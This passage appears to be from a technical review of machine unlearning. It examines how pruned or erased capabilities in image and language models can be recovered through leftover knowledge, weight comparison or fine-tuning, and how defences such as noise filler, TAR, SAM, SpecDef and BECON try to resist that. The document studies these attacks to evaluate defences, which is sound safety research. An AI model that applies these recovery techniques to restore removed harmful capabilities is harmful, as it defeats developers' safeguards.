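A pruned network can help an attacker in two ways, and Zhang and colleagues' attack needs both. The network may contain a structural trace, such as a pattern of zeros, that shows where the edit was. It may also contain leftover knowledge, meaning whatever the surviving weights still hold that helps to rebuild the capability.

Zhang and colleagues also experimented with SalUn and Scissorhands, two methods that find the weights most important to a concept and then retrain them instead of leaving them at zero. An outsider would see no zeros marking these weights, but Zhang and colleagues knew which ones the methods had selected. They zeroed those weights and filled the gaps as before. Average accuracy on the erased classes rose from 21% to 66% for Scissorhands and 68% for SalUn. The other weights still held knowledge of the erased classes,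 and an outsider would have lacked only the information about which weights to zero. Filling the gaps with random noise, a defence Zhang and colleagues propose, hides their location but doesn't change the surviving weights.

Zeroing weights can leave a structural trace that isn't visible in the weights themselves. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to reproduce colours, keeping red in a dimension they could later zero. These networks rescale their activation vectors to a fixed length. Once the red dimension is zeroed, a red input may produce an unusually short vector before rescaling, so someone who tried many colours could notice which one was missing. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether this would help a real attacker. They also tried removing the dimension entirely, which hides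 the deletion but probably leaves an imprint on the remaining dimensions.

Whole neurons are harder to reconstruct than scattered weights. ConceptPrune leaves most of each row and column intact, so every missing weight has surviving neighbours. Zeroing a whole neuron empties its row in one weight matrix and its column in the next, so correlations within those matrices can't be used to estimate its values. An attacker can instead retrain the network without knowing which weights were zeroed, because the gradient gives an update for every weight, including those in neurons the edit didn't change.

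### Retraining after whole neurons are gone

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) zeroed whole neurons to remove language models' ability to write computer code. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activation on code by its average activation on general text, then zeroed those with the highest scores. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, this reduced accuracy on code by about 80% and accuracy on other text by about 20%. They suspected that their method was more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but they didn't check because retraining such large models was too expensive.

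They removed neurons in rounds and recalculated the scores each time, because other parts of a network can take over from a removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had seen this in a language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), another layer partly compensated during the same calculation, with no retraining. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Rushing and Nanda, 2026) attributes part of the effect to normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's numbers. If one contribution disappears, the rescaling can make the others larger, so compensation doesn't necessarily mean that the network holds a spare copy of the knowledge.

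Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran the retraining test on smaller models. They fine-tuned the models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text, then zeroed the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, had an F1 score of 0.937 before the zeroing and 0.034 afterwards. F1 penalises both missed names and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Retraining brought the score back to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight.

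These scores alone do not show that the pruned model had a head start, because Lo and colleagues retrained it on the original task data, which included labelled place names, and had no reference model to compare it with. The first round of fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so recovery in two epochs is less surprising.

The changes inside the network are better evidence of leftover knowledge. Neurons that came to respond to place names during retraining had often responded to related words before. One had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". After two epochs of retraining, its strongest responses included "Maltese", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". The network's representation of place names also moved from the last layer towards the middle. But Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

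The results for another model, DistilGPT2, are harder to interpret. Zeroing the half of its neurons most associated with place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas zeroing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently missed many of the neurons that this model relied on, so its recovery is weak evidence about whether a removed concept comes back.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) has the controls that this experiment lacked, although its models forgot through further training instead of pruning. The researchers trained speech models on German, then switched them abruptly to French. When trained on German again, these models reached 70% accuracy in fewer steps than models that had never encountered German, including some that had started with English. To locate this advantage, the researchers swapped layers between models that had and had not trained on German.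 Swapping the earliest layers consistently left the smallest difference in relearning speed. The models had therefore kept something useful about German, and much of it was in those layers.

Large language models also regain a pruned behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weights that most helped models answer harmful requests, except those important for ordinary tasks. They needed to zero only 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B the opening words of a harmful answer and let it continue. Pruning reduced the harmfulness of its answers from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

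Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, though some answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the pruning disrupted how the models produced harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. Other results fit this view. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and zeroing weights chosen from examples about malware also reduced hate speech, so those weights were not specific to what the model knew about either subject.

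Orgad and colleagues could not use their method to separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities. A developer who wants to delete virology may therefore find a small set of weights that, when zeroed, stops the model from answering virology questions, but no similarly small set that stores its knowledge of virology.

Developers can also restore a pruned capability by accident. They often prune language models to make them smaller, then retrain them to recover lost performance. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found that models pruned this way lose the ability to respond coherently, so the damage may not be purely a loss of knowledge. A low score right after pruning may therefore partly reflect garbled answers from a model that still has the knowledge, and routine retraining could fix those answers.

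Some of the leftover knowledge is in places that unlearning methods do not usually edit. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that directly edits the parameters encoding a concept. After fine-tuning on related text that left out the test answers, an edited Gemma model reached 51.5% accuracy on the erased concepts, compared with 85.4% for the next most effective method. Pochinkov and Schoots had deliberately left the embeddings alone. These are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or parts of words, and they did not want to blacklist words that the model needs for other subjects. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited the embeddings as well. On Llama-3.1-8B, relearning then brought accuracy back to only 35%, compared with 70 to 76% for earlier methods. Much of the accuracy that the other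 models regained apparently depended on embeddings that still carried the concept.

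## Hiding where weights were removed

Zeros are easy to find, so Zhang and colleagues propose giving the removed weights random values instead. The developer chooses which weights to remove as before, then draws each new value from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Ordinary weights in each layer of the image generator have roughly the same distribution. The method needs no retraining, and the random values hold no information about the erased concept.

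### The chance that a small weight is filler

If the random values are much smaller than ordinary weights, an attacker can look for weights suspiciously close to zero. Zhang and colleagues give the probability that a weight between −w and w is filler:

p(w) = α·erf(w / (√2·σ_M)) / [α·erf(w / (√2·σ_M)) + (1 − α)·erf(w / (√2·σ_U))]

Here α is the share of weights the developer edited, and σ_M and σ_U are the standard deviations (spreads) of the filler and the untouched weights. The function erf gives the share of each bell curve within w of zero, so the top line counts the filler in that range and the bottom line counts all the weights in it.

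When w is very small, each share is proportional to w/σ, so w cancels out:

p ≈ (α/σ_M) / (α/σ_M + (1 − α)/σ_U)

Suppose the developer edited 1% of the weights and the filler has a tenth of the ordinary spread. With σ_U = 1 and σ_M = 0.1, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 9%. The table shows how this probability changes with the spread. It includes a column for 3% because ConceptPrune edits just under 3% of the entries in the weight tables it changes, and an attacker who knows the method would search only those weight tables.

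| Spread of the filler | 1% of weights edited | 3% of weights edited |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary weights | 1% | 3% |
| A tenth | 9% | 24% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 76% |
| A thousandth | 91% | 97% |

When the filler has the same spread as the ordinary weights, an attacker can't use a weight's size to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues say that a larger spread hides the filler better but damages the model. But once the filler's spread exceeds that of the ordinary weights, unusually large values start to reveal it. If both sets of weights are Gaussian, 1% are filler and the filler has twice the ordinary spread, a weight more than four ordinary standard deviations from zero has an 88% chance of being filler. Only about 5% of the filler lies that far out, so this would expose just part of the edit.

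### What the noise does to the model

Zhang and colleagues tested six levels of noise as filler for the weights they had pruned to erase the concept "golf ball" from a model. A classifier recognised 81% of the model's golf balls before pruning and 16% after ordinary zeroing. With noise at the four weakest levels it recognised 16 to 18%, so weak noise did not undo the erasure. It recognised 15% at the fifth level and none at the strongest, but the strongest noise also damaged the model's pictures of other objects, so the zero does not show better erasure. Averaged over all 12 erased classes, accuracy was 8% with zeroing, between 7 and 10% at the first five noise levels, and 2% at the strongest.

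It is hard to say how well hidden the filler was at each level because the main text calls the levels variances and the appendix calls them standard deviations. The levels run from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹. A variance of 10⁻⁶ is a standard deviation of 10⁻³, so at the weakest level the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their recovery attack on the filled models. Average accuracy on the erased classes reached only 6% at the weakest noise level and 11% at 10⁻², compared with 54% when the removed weights were left at zero. However, they do not explain how the attack selected which weights to replace. If the weakest filler really had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, an attacker could find nearly all of it by looking for the weights closest to zero, and recovery should have worked about as well as before. The low accuracy suggests that the attack did not select weights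 this way. The result is evidence that the defence works against an attacker who does not adapt to it, but a fairer test would let the attacker look for the filler first.

### Looking at a weight's neighbours

The formula treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the correlations between rows and columns that the recovery attack relied on. Random filler doesn't follow these correlations, so an attacker could look for it by estimating each weight from the rest of the table and comparing the estimate with the stored value.

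Most such estimates are too rough to be much use for judging a single weight, but the largest fifth in the original attack had the right sign 96% of the time. If the same rate holds for ordinary weights, their signs disagree with the largest estimates 4% of the time. Filler has random signs, so it disagrees half the time. If 1% of the weights are filler, a weight whose sign disagrees with one of the largest estimates has an 11% chance of being filler, even when the spreads match perfectly. The true figure could well be lower, because the 96% comes from weights that ConceptPrune had selected and filler elsewhere in the table would make the estimates worse.

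The edits also cluster, which makes them easier to find. In ConceptPrune's scoring, an activation that responds strongly to churches raises the scores of a whole column of weights. ConceptPrune does not change the table that produces these activations, so an attacker who knows the concept can run the edited model on prompts with and without churches and see which activations grow. Edits in earlier layers would make the result somewhat less clear. If the attacker found columns in which 20% of the weights were filler, the same wrong-sign test would give a 76% chance instead of 11%.

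These are only calculations. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether filler stands out against its row and column, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied methods that change one fact in a language model, such as the country where a company is based, by adding a single pattern to one table of weights. Any table is a sum of such patterns, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition lists them from strongest to weakest. Because the edit has to override the old fact, its pattern tends to be among the strongest. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the strongest patterns, without using the original weights or any information about the edit. At the best setting for each model, this restored the original answer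 for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5.

They could also distinguish edited tables from untouched ones. As they removed more patterns from a table, GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of the same text if the table had been edited, and 1.37 if it had not. So an edit can be obvious in the table as a whole even if no single weight looks odd. But Gaussian filler is spread thinly over many patterns, so this method may not detect it.

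### Comparing with a public original

An attacker doesn't need any of this statistical work if the original model is public. They can subtract one set of weights from the other, and every position where the result isn't zero is an edit. The original also supplies the missing values. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator in these experiments, is public, so anyone who wants to generate churches can use the original.

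Subtraction is more useful to an attacker when the edited model has improvements that the original lacks, such as those from later training. That training would change many weights slightly, so the attacker would have to look for unusually large differences. Copying the original values back into those weights might then restore the capability and keep the improvements, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

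Unlearning by further training has the same weakness. The LessWrong post *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* describes an attack on LUNAR, a method that trains a model to respond to questions about the facts being removed as if it did not know the answers. The attacker subtracted the original weights from the edited ones and found that the difference was almost entirely a single pattern. Blocking the matching direction in the model's activations brought accuracy on those facts back to 100%.

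Comparing a model with its unlearned version can also expose the deleted data. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) introduced attacks that use the differences between the two to infer the features and labels of the deleted examples. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several such attacks on image models. One attack reconstructed chest X-rays with an average squared error of 0.064, compared with 0.208 for a basic method that did not use the unlearned model.

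Even a perfect reference model, retrained from scratch without the deleted text, can reveal what its developer removed if the earlier version is also available. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts the deleted text by comparing a language model's outputs before and after such retraining. A developer who wants to hide an edit therefore has to make it before publishing any version of the model.

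### Excision, reordering and rescaling

Excising neurons leaves no gaps for an attacker without the original model to examine or fill, but it narrows the layer they came from, which could show where the deletion happened. A developer could avoid this by removing the same number of neurons from every layer. There seem to be no experiments on whether an attacker could tell from the remaining neurons which ones were removed.

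Anyone who has the original model can identify the missing neurons. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to tell whether one model derives from another. Their method runs both models on the same text, measures how similarly each pair of neurons responds, and finds the best one-to-one pairing. They applied it to Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta had made by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. The pruning cut each feed-forward layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192, and the pairing identified which neurons had probably survived. Meta removed the other 6,144, but their weights are still in the public 8B model.

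A developer could try to defeat such comparisons by rearranging the network without changing what it computes. The simplest way is to reorder the neurons in a layer and reorder the next layer's columns to match. The developer could also rescale the neurons. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 0.6 has an activation of 0.5 on the input (1, 1, 0) and contributes 0.3 to the next layer. If the developer doubles the incoming weights and halves the outgoing one, the activation becomes 1.0 and the contribution is still 0.3. Rescaling works when f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, because doubling the input to f then doubles its output.

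Both changes make plain subtraction useless, because the weights no longer line up. But they do not hide a cut from someone who has only the edited model. A zero stays zero when the developer reorders or rescales the table. Weights that shared a row or column still share one, and rescaling by positive numbers keeps their signs, so the correlations that the recovery attack relies on remain. Reordering does not slow relearning either, since ordinary training changes each neuron's weights in the same way whatever its position.

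Reordering also doesn't protect against someone who has the original model. Zhu and colleagues designed their pairing method to work on reordered networks. When they retrained one of the feed-forward layers from random weights, the method still linked the two related models.

A more elaborate way to hide a removal is to add neurons. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* to stop owners from finding watermarks, which are hidden marks in a network's weights that prove who made it. They added dummy neurons that leave the output unchanged. Some come in groups whose contributions cancel out, and others replace one neuron with two that together do the same job. They then rescaled and shuffled the neurons to make the dummies hard to distinguish from the rest. All nine watermarking schemes they tested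 failed, and Yan and colleagues could recover a watermark only by using the original model. A developer could use the same method to restore a layer to its original width after removing neurons from it.

Three years later, *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to reverse the disguise without access to the original network. Dummy neurons leave the output unchanged only if their effects cancel or add up exactly, and those relationships can be detected. Jiang and colleagues ran a few inputs through the network, looked for neurons that were always inactive or whose activations were always proportional to one another, and merged or deleted them throughout the network. They recovered the watermark in every case.

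These experiments used image networks with watermarks, and the method does not carry its changes through attention layers, so it may not transfer easily to language models. Removing the dummies from an excised network would show how narrow the layer really is but would not bring back the missing neurons. None of the three papers tested rearrangement as a way to hide unlearning.

### Detecting unlearning from behaviour

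An edit can also be visible in how a model behaves. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell original language models from versions that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU or negative preference optimization. The classifier used either the models' written answers or their final activations, just before the scoring of possible next words. It could exceed 90% accuracy even when the questions were unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

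The written answers were much less revealing for small models. According to a summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the classifier identified RMU from answers to general-knowledge questions 96% of the time in Yi-34B but only 54% of the time in Zephyr-7B. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier did much better with activations, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can read. Chen and colleagues show that RMU's effect on activations can also be clearer in earlier layers than in the final one.

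The classifier has to be trained on examples from both original and unlearned models. An attacker who has only the edited model would have to train the classifier on other models, and it often but not always transfers. Detecting that a model has unlearned something also does not show which weights changed. Chen and colleagues did not test pruned models filled with noise, so it is unknown whether those leave a similar mark.

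Other attacks try to find out what a model has forgotten, which Zhang and colleagues assumed was already known. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes using an image classifier's weights to infer which class it has forgotten. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker may be able to identify what a language model has unlearned even if they cannot recover the knowledge.

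In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) recovered forgotten information only by asking the models questions. Their attack combines question templates with a list of candidate names and uses the retain data to choose the most informative combinations. In tests on three language models, it identified every forgotten name, then reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. The unlearning methods they attacked all teach a model to refuse or deflect, and the refusals revealed the forgotten subjects. A model that forgot because weights were removed might answer wrongly instead of refusing, which would leave this attack with fewer refusals to exploit.

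## Training the weights to resist relearning

Noise can hide which weights a developer removed, but an attacker can fine-tune the whole network without knowing which they were. Developers can try to train the weights so that fine-tuning on the forget data recovers little of the deleted capability or takes too long to be worthwhile. The aim is tamper resistance, the degree to which an edit survives deliberate changes by someone who has the weights.

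### An attacker inside the training objective

Ordinary unlearning methods do not account for what happens to the model afterwards. One such method is negative preference optimization (NPO), which is more stable than gradient ascent because its loss levels off as the forgotten answers become less likely. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used NPO to unlearn the WMDP biosecurity material from Zephyr-7B. After they fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set, it again gave harmful answers much like the original model's.

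Their remedy is to include the attacker in the objective, which they write as a min-max problem. In terms of the losses on forget and retain data, it is:

minimise over θ: max over δ of [−L_forget(θ + δ)] + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, δ is the change an attacker makes to them, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. Because of the minus sign, the maximum is at the change that lowers the forget loss most, which is the strongest attack. The developer looks for weights that have a low retain loss and whose forget loss stays high even after that attack. The size of δ needs a limit, since an attacker who could make any change to the weights could swap in a different model.

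Suppose model A has a forget loss of 6, which the strongest permitted attack lowers to 1. Model B has a forget loss of 4, which the attack lowers to 3.5. If both handle retain data equally well, ordinary unlearning favours A and the min-max objective favours B.

Nobody can search every possible change to billions of weights, so developers replace the maximum over all changes with something easier to compute. They can simulate a few attacks, calculate which very small change would restore the most capability, or shape the loss so that any attack by gradient descent is slow.

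### Simulating the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues took the first approach in TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its training loop, which repeats these steps:

1. Choose an attack at random from a prepared set, and run several steps of it on the current model.
2. Measure how harmful the attacked model is. In their version, this loss is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.
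3. Calculate how the weights from before the attack should change to lower that loss.
4. Add a retain loss, which penalises errors on harmless text and any drift of the activations from their original values, and update the weights.

This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on the results of further training. For unlearning, step 2 can measure how much forgotten knowledge the attack restored.

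The simulated attacks have to be short because the developer runs them at every update. Kuo and colleagues ran 750 updates, each with 4 to 16 attack steps. A real attacker can take hundreds of steps and choose a learning rate that the developer never simulated.

IMMA, an earlier method for image generators, also simulates fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a version of Stable Diffusion that had unlearned nudity. A detector counted 346 instances of nudity in pictures from the original generator and 59 after unlearning. Fine-tuning raised the count to 311 without IMMA and to 128 with it. In another test, fine-tuning restored Van Gogh's style within ten epochs despite IMMA.

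SEAM, another defence that Kuo and colleagues describe, is designed so that fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers damages it. During training, the developer pushes the gradient on harmful answers to point opposite to the gradient on ordinary text. A fine-tuning step that makes harmful answers more likely should then also make the model worse at everything else, and so of little use to the attacker.

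### Protecting against every small change

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) requires no simulated fine-tuning. It finds weights where the loss stays low if the weights move slightly, and researchers first developed it to help models perform well on new data. Fan and colleagues noticed that the same calculation applies to the min-max objective when δ can be any change of length ρ or less.

For a very small change, the loss surface is nearly a flat slope, so the strongest attack is a step straight downhill:

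δ = −ρ × g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the forget loss and ‖g‖ is its length. If g = (3, 4), then ‖g‖ = 5. With ρ = 0.01, the attacker's change that lowers the forget loss most is (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers it by about ρ‖g‖ = 0.05. The developer therefore wants L_forget − ρ‖g‖ to be large. That means a high forget loss with a small gradient, so that no small change by the attacker lowers the loss much.

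Flattening the loss surface exactly would require the Hessian, a table that records how the slope along each weight changes as any weight moves. For a model with 8 billion weights, this table would have 64 billion billion entries. SAM usually avoids this by calculating the gradient twice. The developer calculates the gradient g, moves the weights by δ, calculates the gradient again there, and uses the second gradient to update the original weights.

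Fan and colleagues also tried other ways to smooth the loss, including averaging weights from different points in training. They report that SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text. The models also resisted prompts written to get around the unlearning.

But the guarantee covers only changes of length ρ, and fine-tuning can move the weights much further. The straight-line approximation also becomes less accurate as ρ grows, so a developer can't fix this just by choosing a larger ρ.

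Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, simulate the attack in the model's activations instead. Their method first finds the attention heads (parts of an attention layer that work in parallel) that matter most for the forget data. It then alternates between adjusting a small disturbance to those heads so that the model answers as it did before unlearning, and applying RMU to the weights. In their tests on Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on ten forget examples brought a plain RMU model's accuracy back to 48.4%, and their method resisted relearning better than the alternatives.

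### Making gradient descent slow

Developers who immunise a model assume that an attacker will fine-tune it, and they try to make this take too many steps. The method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes in a given direction.

Suppose the weights are a distance d from the values that would restore the capability, along a direction with curvature h. If the loss is a simple bowl, the slope there is h × d, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

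new d = (1 − ηh) × d

Now suppose the direction the attacker needs has a curvature of only 0.01, while another direction has a curvature of 100. The same learning rate applies to both. At a rate of 0.03, each step multiplies any error in the steep direction by 1 − 3 = −2, so the error doubles in size every step and the model soon breaks. The steep direction is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/100 = 0.02. Even just under that limit, each step closes only about 0.02% of the remaining distance in the direction the attacker needs.

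| Curvature in the two directions | Learning rate | Distance left after one step | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 100 | just under 0.02 | 99.98% | about 3,500 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 69 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. It is 10,000 in the first row and 1 in the others. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used it to define an immunised model. They study an attacker who freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. A model is immunised if three conditions hold:

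- The condition number for the harmful task is much larger than it would be without the immunised network.
- The condition number for permitted tasks is no larger than it would otherwise be.
- The model still performs well on its original task.

Training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One falls as the condition number for harmful data rises, and the other falls as the condition number for permitted data drops.

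It isn't always possible to meet all three conditions. Zheng and colleagues show that, for a network that only multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, if harmful and permitted data vary most and least along the same directions, no choice of weights can slow learning on one and speed it up on the other. This could be a serious problem for virology, since virology texts probably share many patterns with permitted biology texts.

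Zheng and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, treating recognition of one digit as harmful and recognition of another as permitted. It succeeded for all 90 pairs of digits. They then immunised two ImageNet classifiers against learning to tell car models apart. In a vision transformer, the condition number rose about eightfold for cars and fell by about two thirds for ImageNet, and ImageNet accuracy rose by one percentage point. In ResNet18, a smaller network, the condition number for cars rose only 2.4-fold, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68% to 62%. They did not test the method on language models or against attackers who retrain the entire network.

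### Optimisers that rescale each direction

The worked example assumes plain gradient descent, with one learning rate for every direction. People who fine-tune language models usually use Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps.

In the simplest case, rescaling removes the protection. Suppose each of the two directions in the example is a single weight, and the optimiser divides each gradient by that weight's curvature. Each step then multiplies the distance in both directions by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, as if both curvatures were 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the distance halves in 69 steps.

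But the steep direction may be a mixture of weights. If the steep direction changes both weights by equal amounts and the shallow one changes them by opposite amounts, the Hessian is:

```
  50.005   49.995
  49.995   50.005
```

Each weight on its own has a curvature of 50.005, so the optimiser divides both gradients by the same number. The condition number is still 10,000, so halving the distance still takes about 3,500 steps. An optimiser could correct this only if it also used the off-diagonal entries, but a large model has too many of them to calculate in full.

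Rosati and colleagues used this in a defence called SpecDef, which multiplies the strongest patterns in a few of the model's weight tables by a large factor, then adds layers that cancel the change. The model's answers stay almost the same, but the loss becomes extremely steep in some directions, mostly ones that mix weights from different layers. They applied it to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned the WMDP biosecurity material. With a factor of 10,000, fine-tuning with a standard version of Adam always wrecked the model within 20 steps, at all five learning rates they tried.

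They then tried three optimisers that adapt to curvature. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature of each weight separately, and Muon evens out the strengths of the patterns in each update. None of them could train the model once the factor was large enough. At smaller factors, the defence could speed up relearning. With a factor of 1,000, Muon needed an average of 140 steps to relearn the material at one learning rate, compared with 316 without the defence, although the runs varied widely. Rosati and colleagues also report that these optimisers easily undid earlier defences.

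SpecDef has two serious drawbacks. It blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that many people download open models for. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore fast training by making the model larger, with only a linear increase in size.

They argue that this limit applies to a broad class of defences because a developer has only three ways to slow gradient descent. One is to leave the model in a dip in the loss surface that training can't escape, but such dips are rare in large networks and hard to find. Another is to move the weights far from the values that restore the capability, but a pretrained model is already close to values that suit many tasks. That leaves raising the curvature of the loss surface, which under standard assumptions about networks means changing the weight matrices in a way an informed attacker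 can undo.

### Adding a plateau

A high condition number doesn't guarantee slow relearning, even against plain gradient descent. If the attacker in the worked example needs to travel along the steep direction instead of the shallow one, the condition number is still 10,000. But at a learning rate of 0.01, the distance falls to 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0 in one step.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. The usual formula gives an upper limit on the distance that remains after a number of steps, so the real distance may shrink much faster. They derive a lower limit on how much of the loss remains, which depends on both the condition number and the gradients during relearning. To keep relearning slow, the developer needs a plateau, an area where the loss on the harmful data is high and its gradient is small.

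BECON adds two terms to training. The first penalises how much one small downhill step would lower the harmful loss. This drop is about ρ‖g‖, the same quantity that SAM penalises. The second term raises an estimate of the condition number. To get this estimate, BECON splits each batch of harmful data into smaller groups and calculates the gradient for each. It uses the longest gradient as a stand-in for the largest curvature and the shortest for the smallest, then trains the model to widen the gap between them. This adds only two gradient calculations per update, so it is practical for language models.

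The plateau term seems to provide most of the protection. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. With no defence, a moderation model flagged 24% of the fine-tuned model's answers to malicious prompts. The share was 20% with the condition-number term alone, 10% with the plateau term alone and 4% with both.

They also tested BECON on unlearning by adding both terms to NPO. They made Zephyr-7B forget the WMDP biosecurity material and then fine-tuned it on some of that material. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25%.

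| | Plain NPO | NPO with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| After three epochs of relearning | 51 | 26 |
| After relearning from 60 examples | 63 | 36 |

Before relearning, the plain NPO model scored 26%. With 60 examples it regained almost everything it had lost, while the BECON model regained much less. BECON's improvement is large, but slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Nguyen and colleagues also did not compare the model with one that had never learned the material.

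### Longer and stronger attacks

BECON's protection also wears off. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples and again measured the percentage of flagged answers.

| Length of attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| 20 epochs | 55 | 16 | 27 |
| 50 epochs | 55 | 43 | 50 |
| 100 epochs | 55 | 56 | 53 |

Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. At the highest rate tested, all three defences ended between 54 and 56%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

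That experiment was about refusals. Rosati and colleagues ran a comparable one on unlearning, using versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with different methods to forget the WMDP biosecurity material. The table shows the average number of fine-tuning steps each model needed to score above 60%, at four learning rates. They stopped each run after about 510 steps.

| Method | Score before the attack | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
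|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model's score had risen only to 31% when the run ended, but at the two highest rates it passed 60% after an average of 66 steps. A developer who tested only the lowest rate might wrongly conclude that the knowledge could not be recovered.

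SAM added little to NPO in this test, and the difference was clear only at the highest rate. SAM protects against small changes to the weights, so it should help most against small attacks. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on a few dozen examples in their opening experiment, so their results don't necessarily contradict this one.

Rosati and colleagues also attacked Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. It is the closest model in their experiment to a reference model. At the highest learning rate it needed 126 steps, nearly twice as many as TAR, and at the next highest it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. The comparison is rough, because Deep Ignorance is a different model from Llama and may learn at a different speed, but it suggests that even the most resistant edited model in the table had a head start.

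The broadest test of tamper resistance is *TamperBench*, a benchmark that Hossain, Kowal and colleagues released in February 2026. It subjected 21 open-weight language models to nine kinds of tampering. Some attacks used harmless fine-tuning data, to see whether a user might break the safeguards by accident. Others used harmful data or altered the model's activations directly. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences, including TAR.

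For each attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings, such as different learning rates. They discarded results that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, then kept the most harmful of the rest. This limit matters because tampering can produce a model that agrees to every request but is no longer capable enough to be dangerous. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the answers complied with the request and how specific and convincing they were. Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

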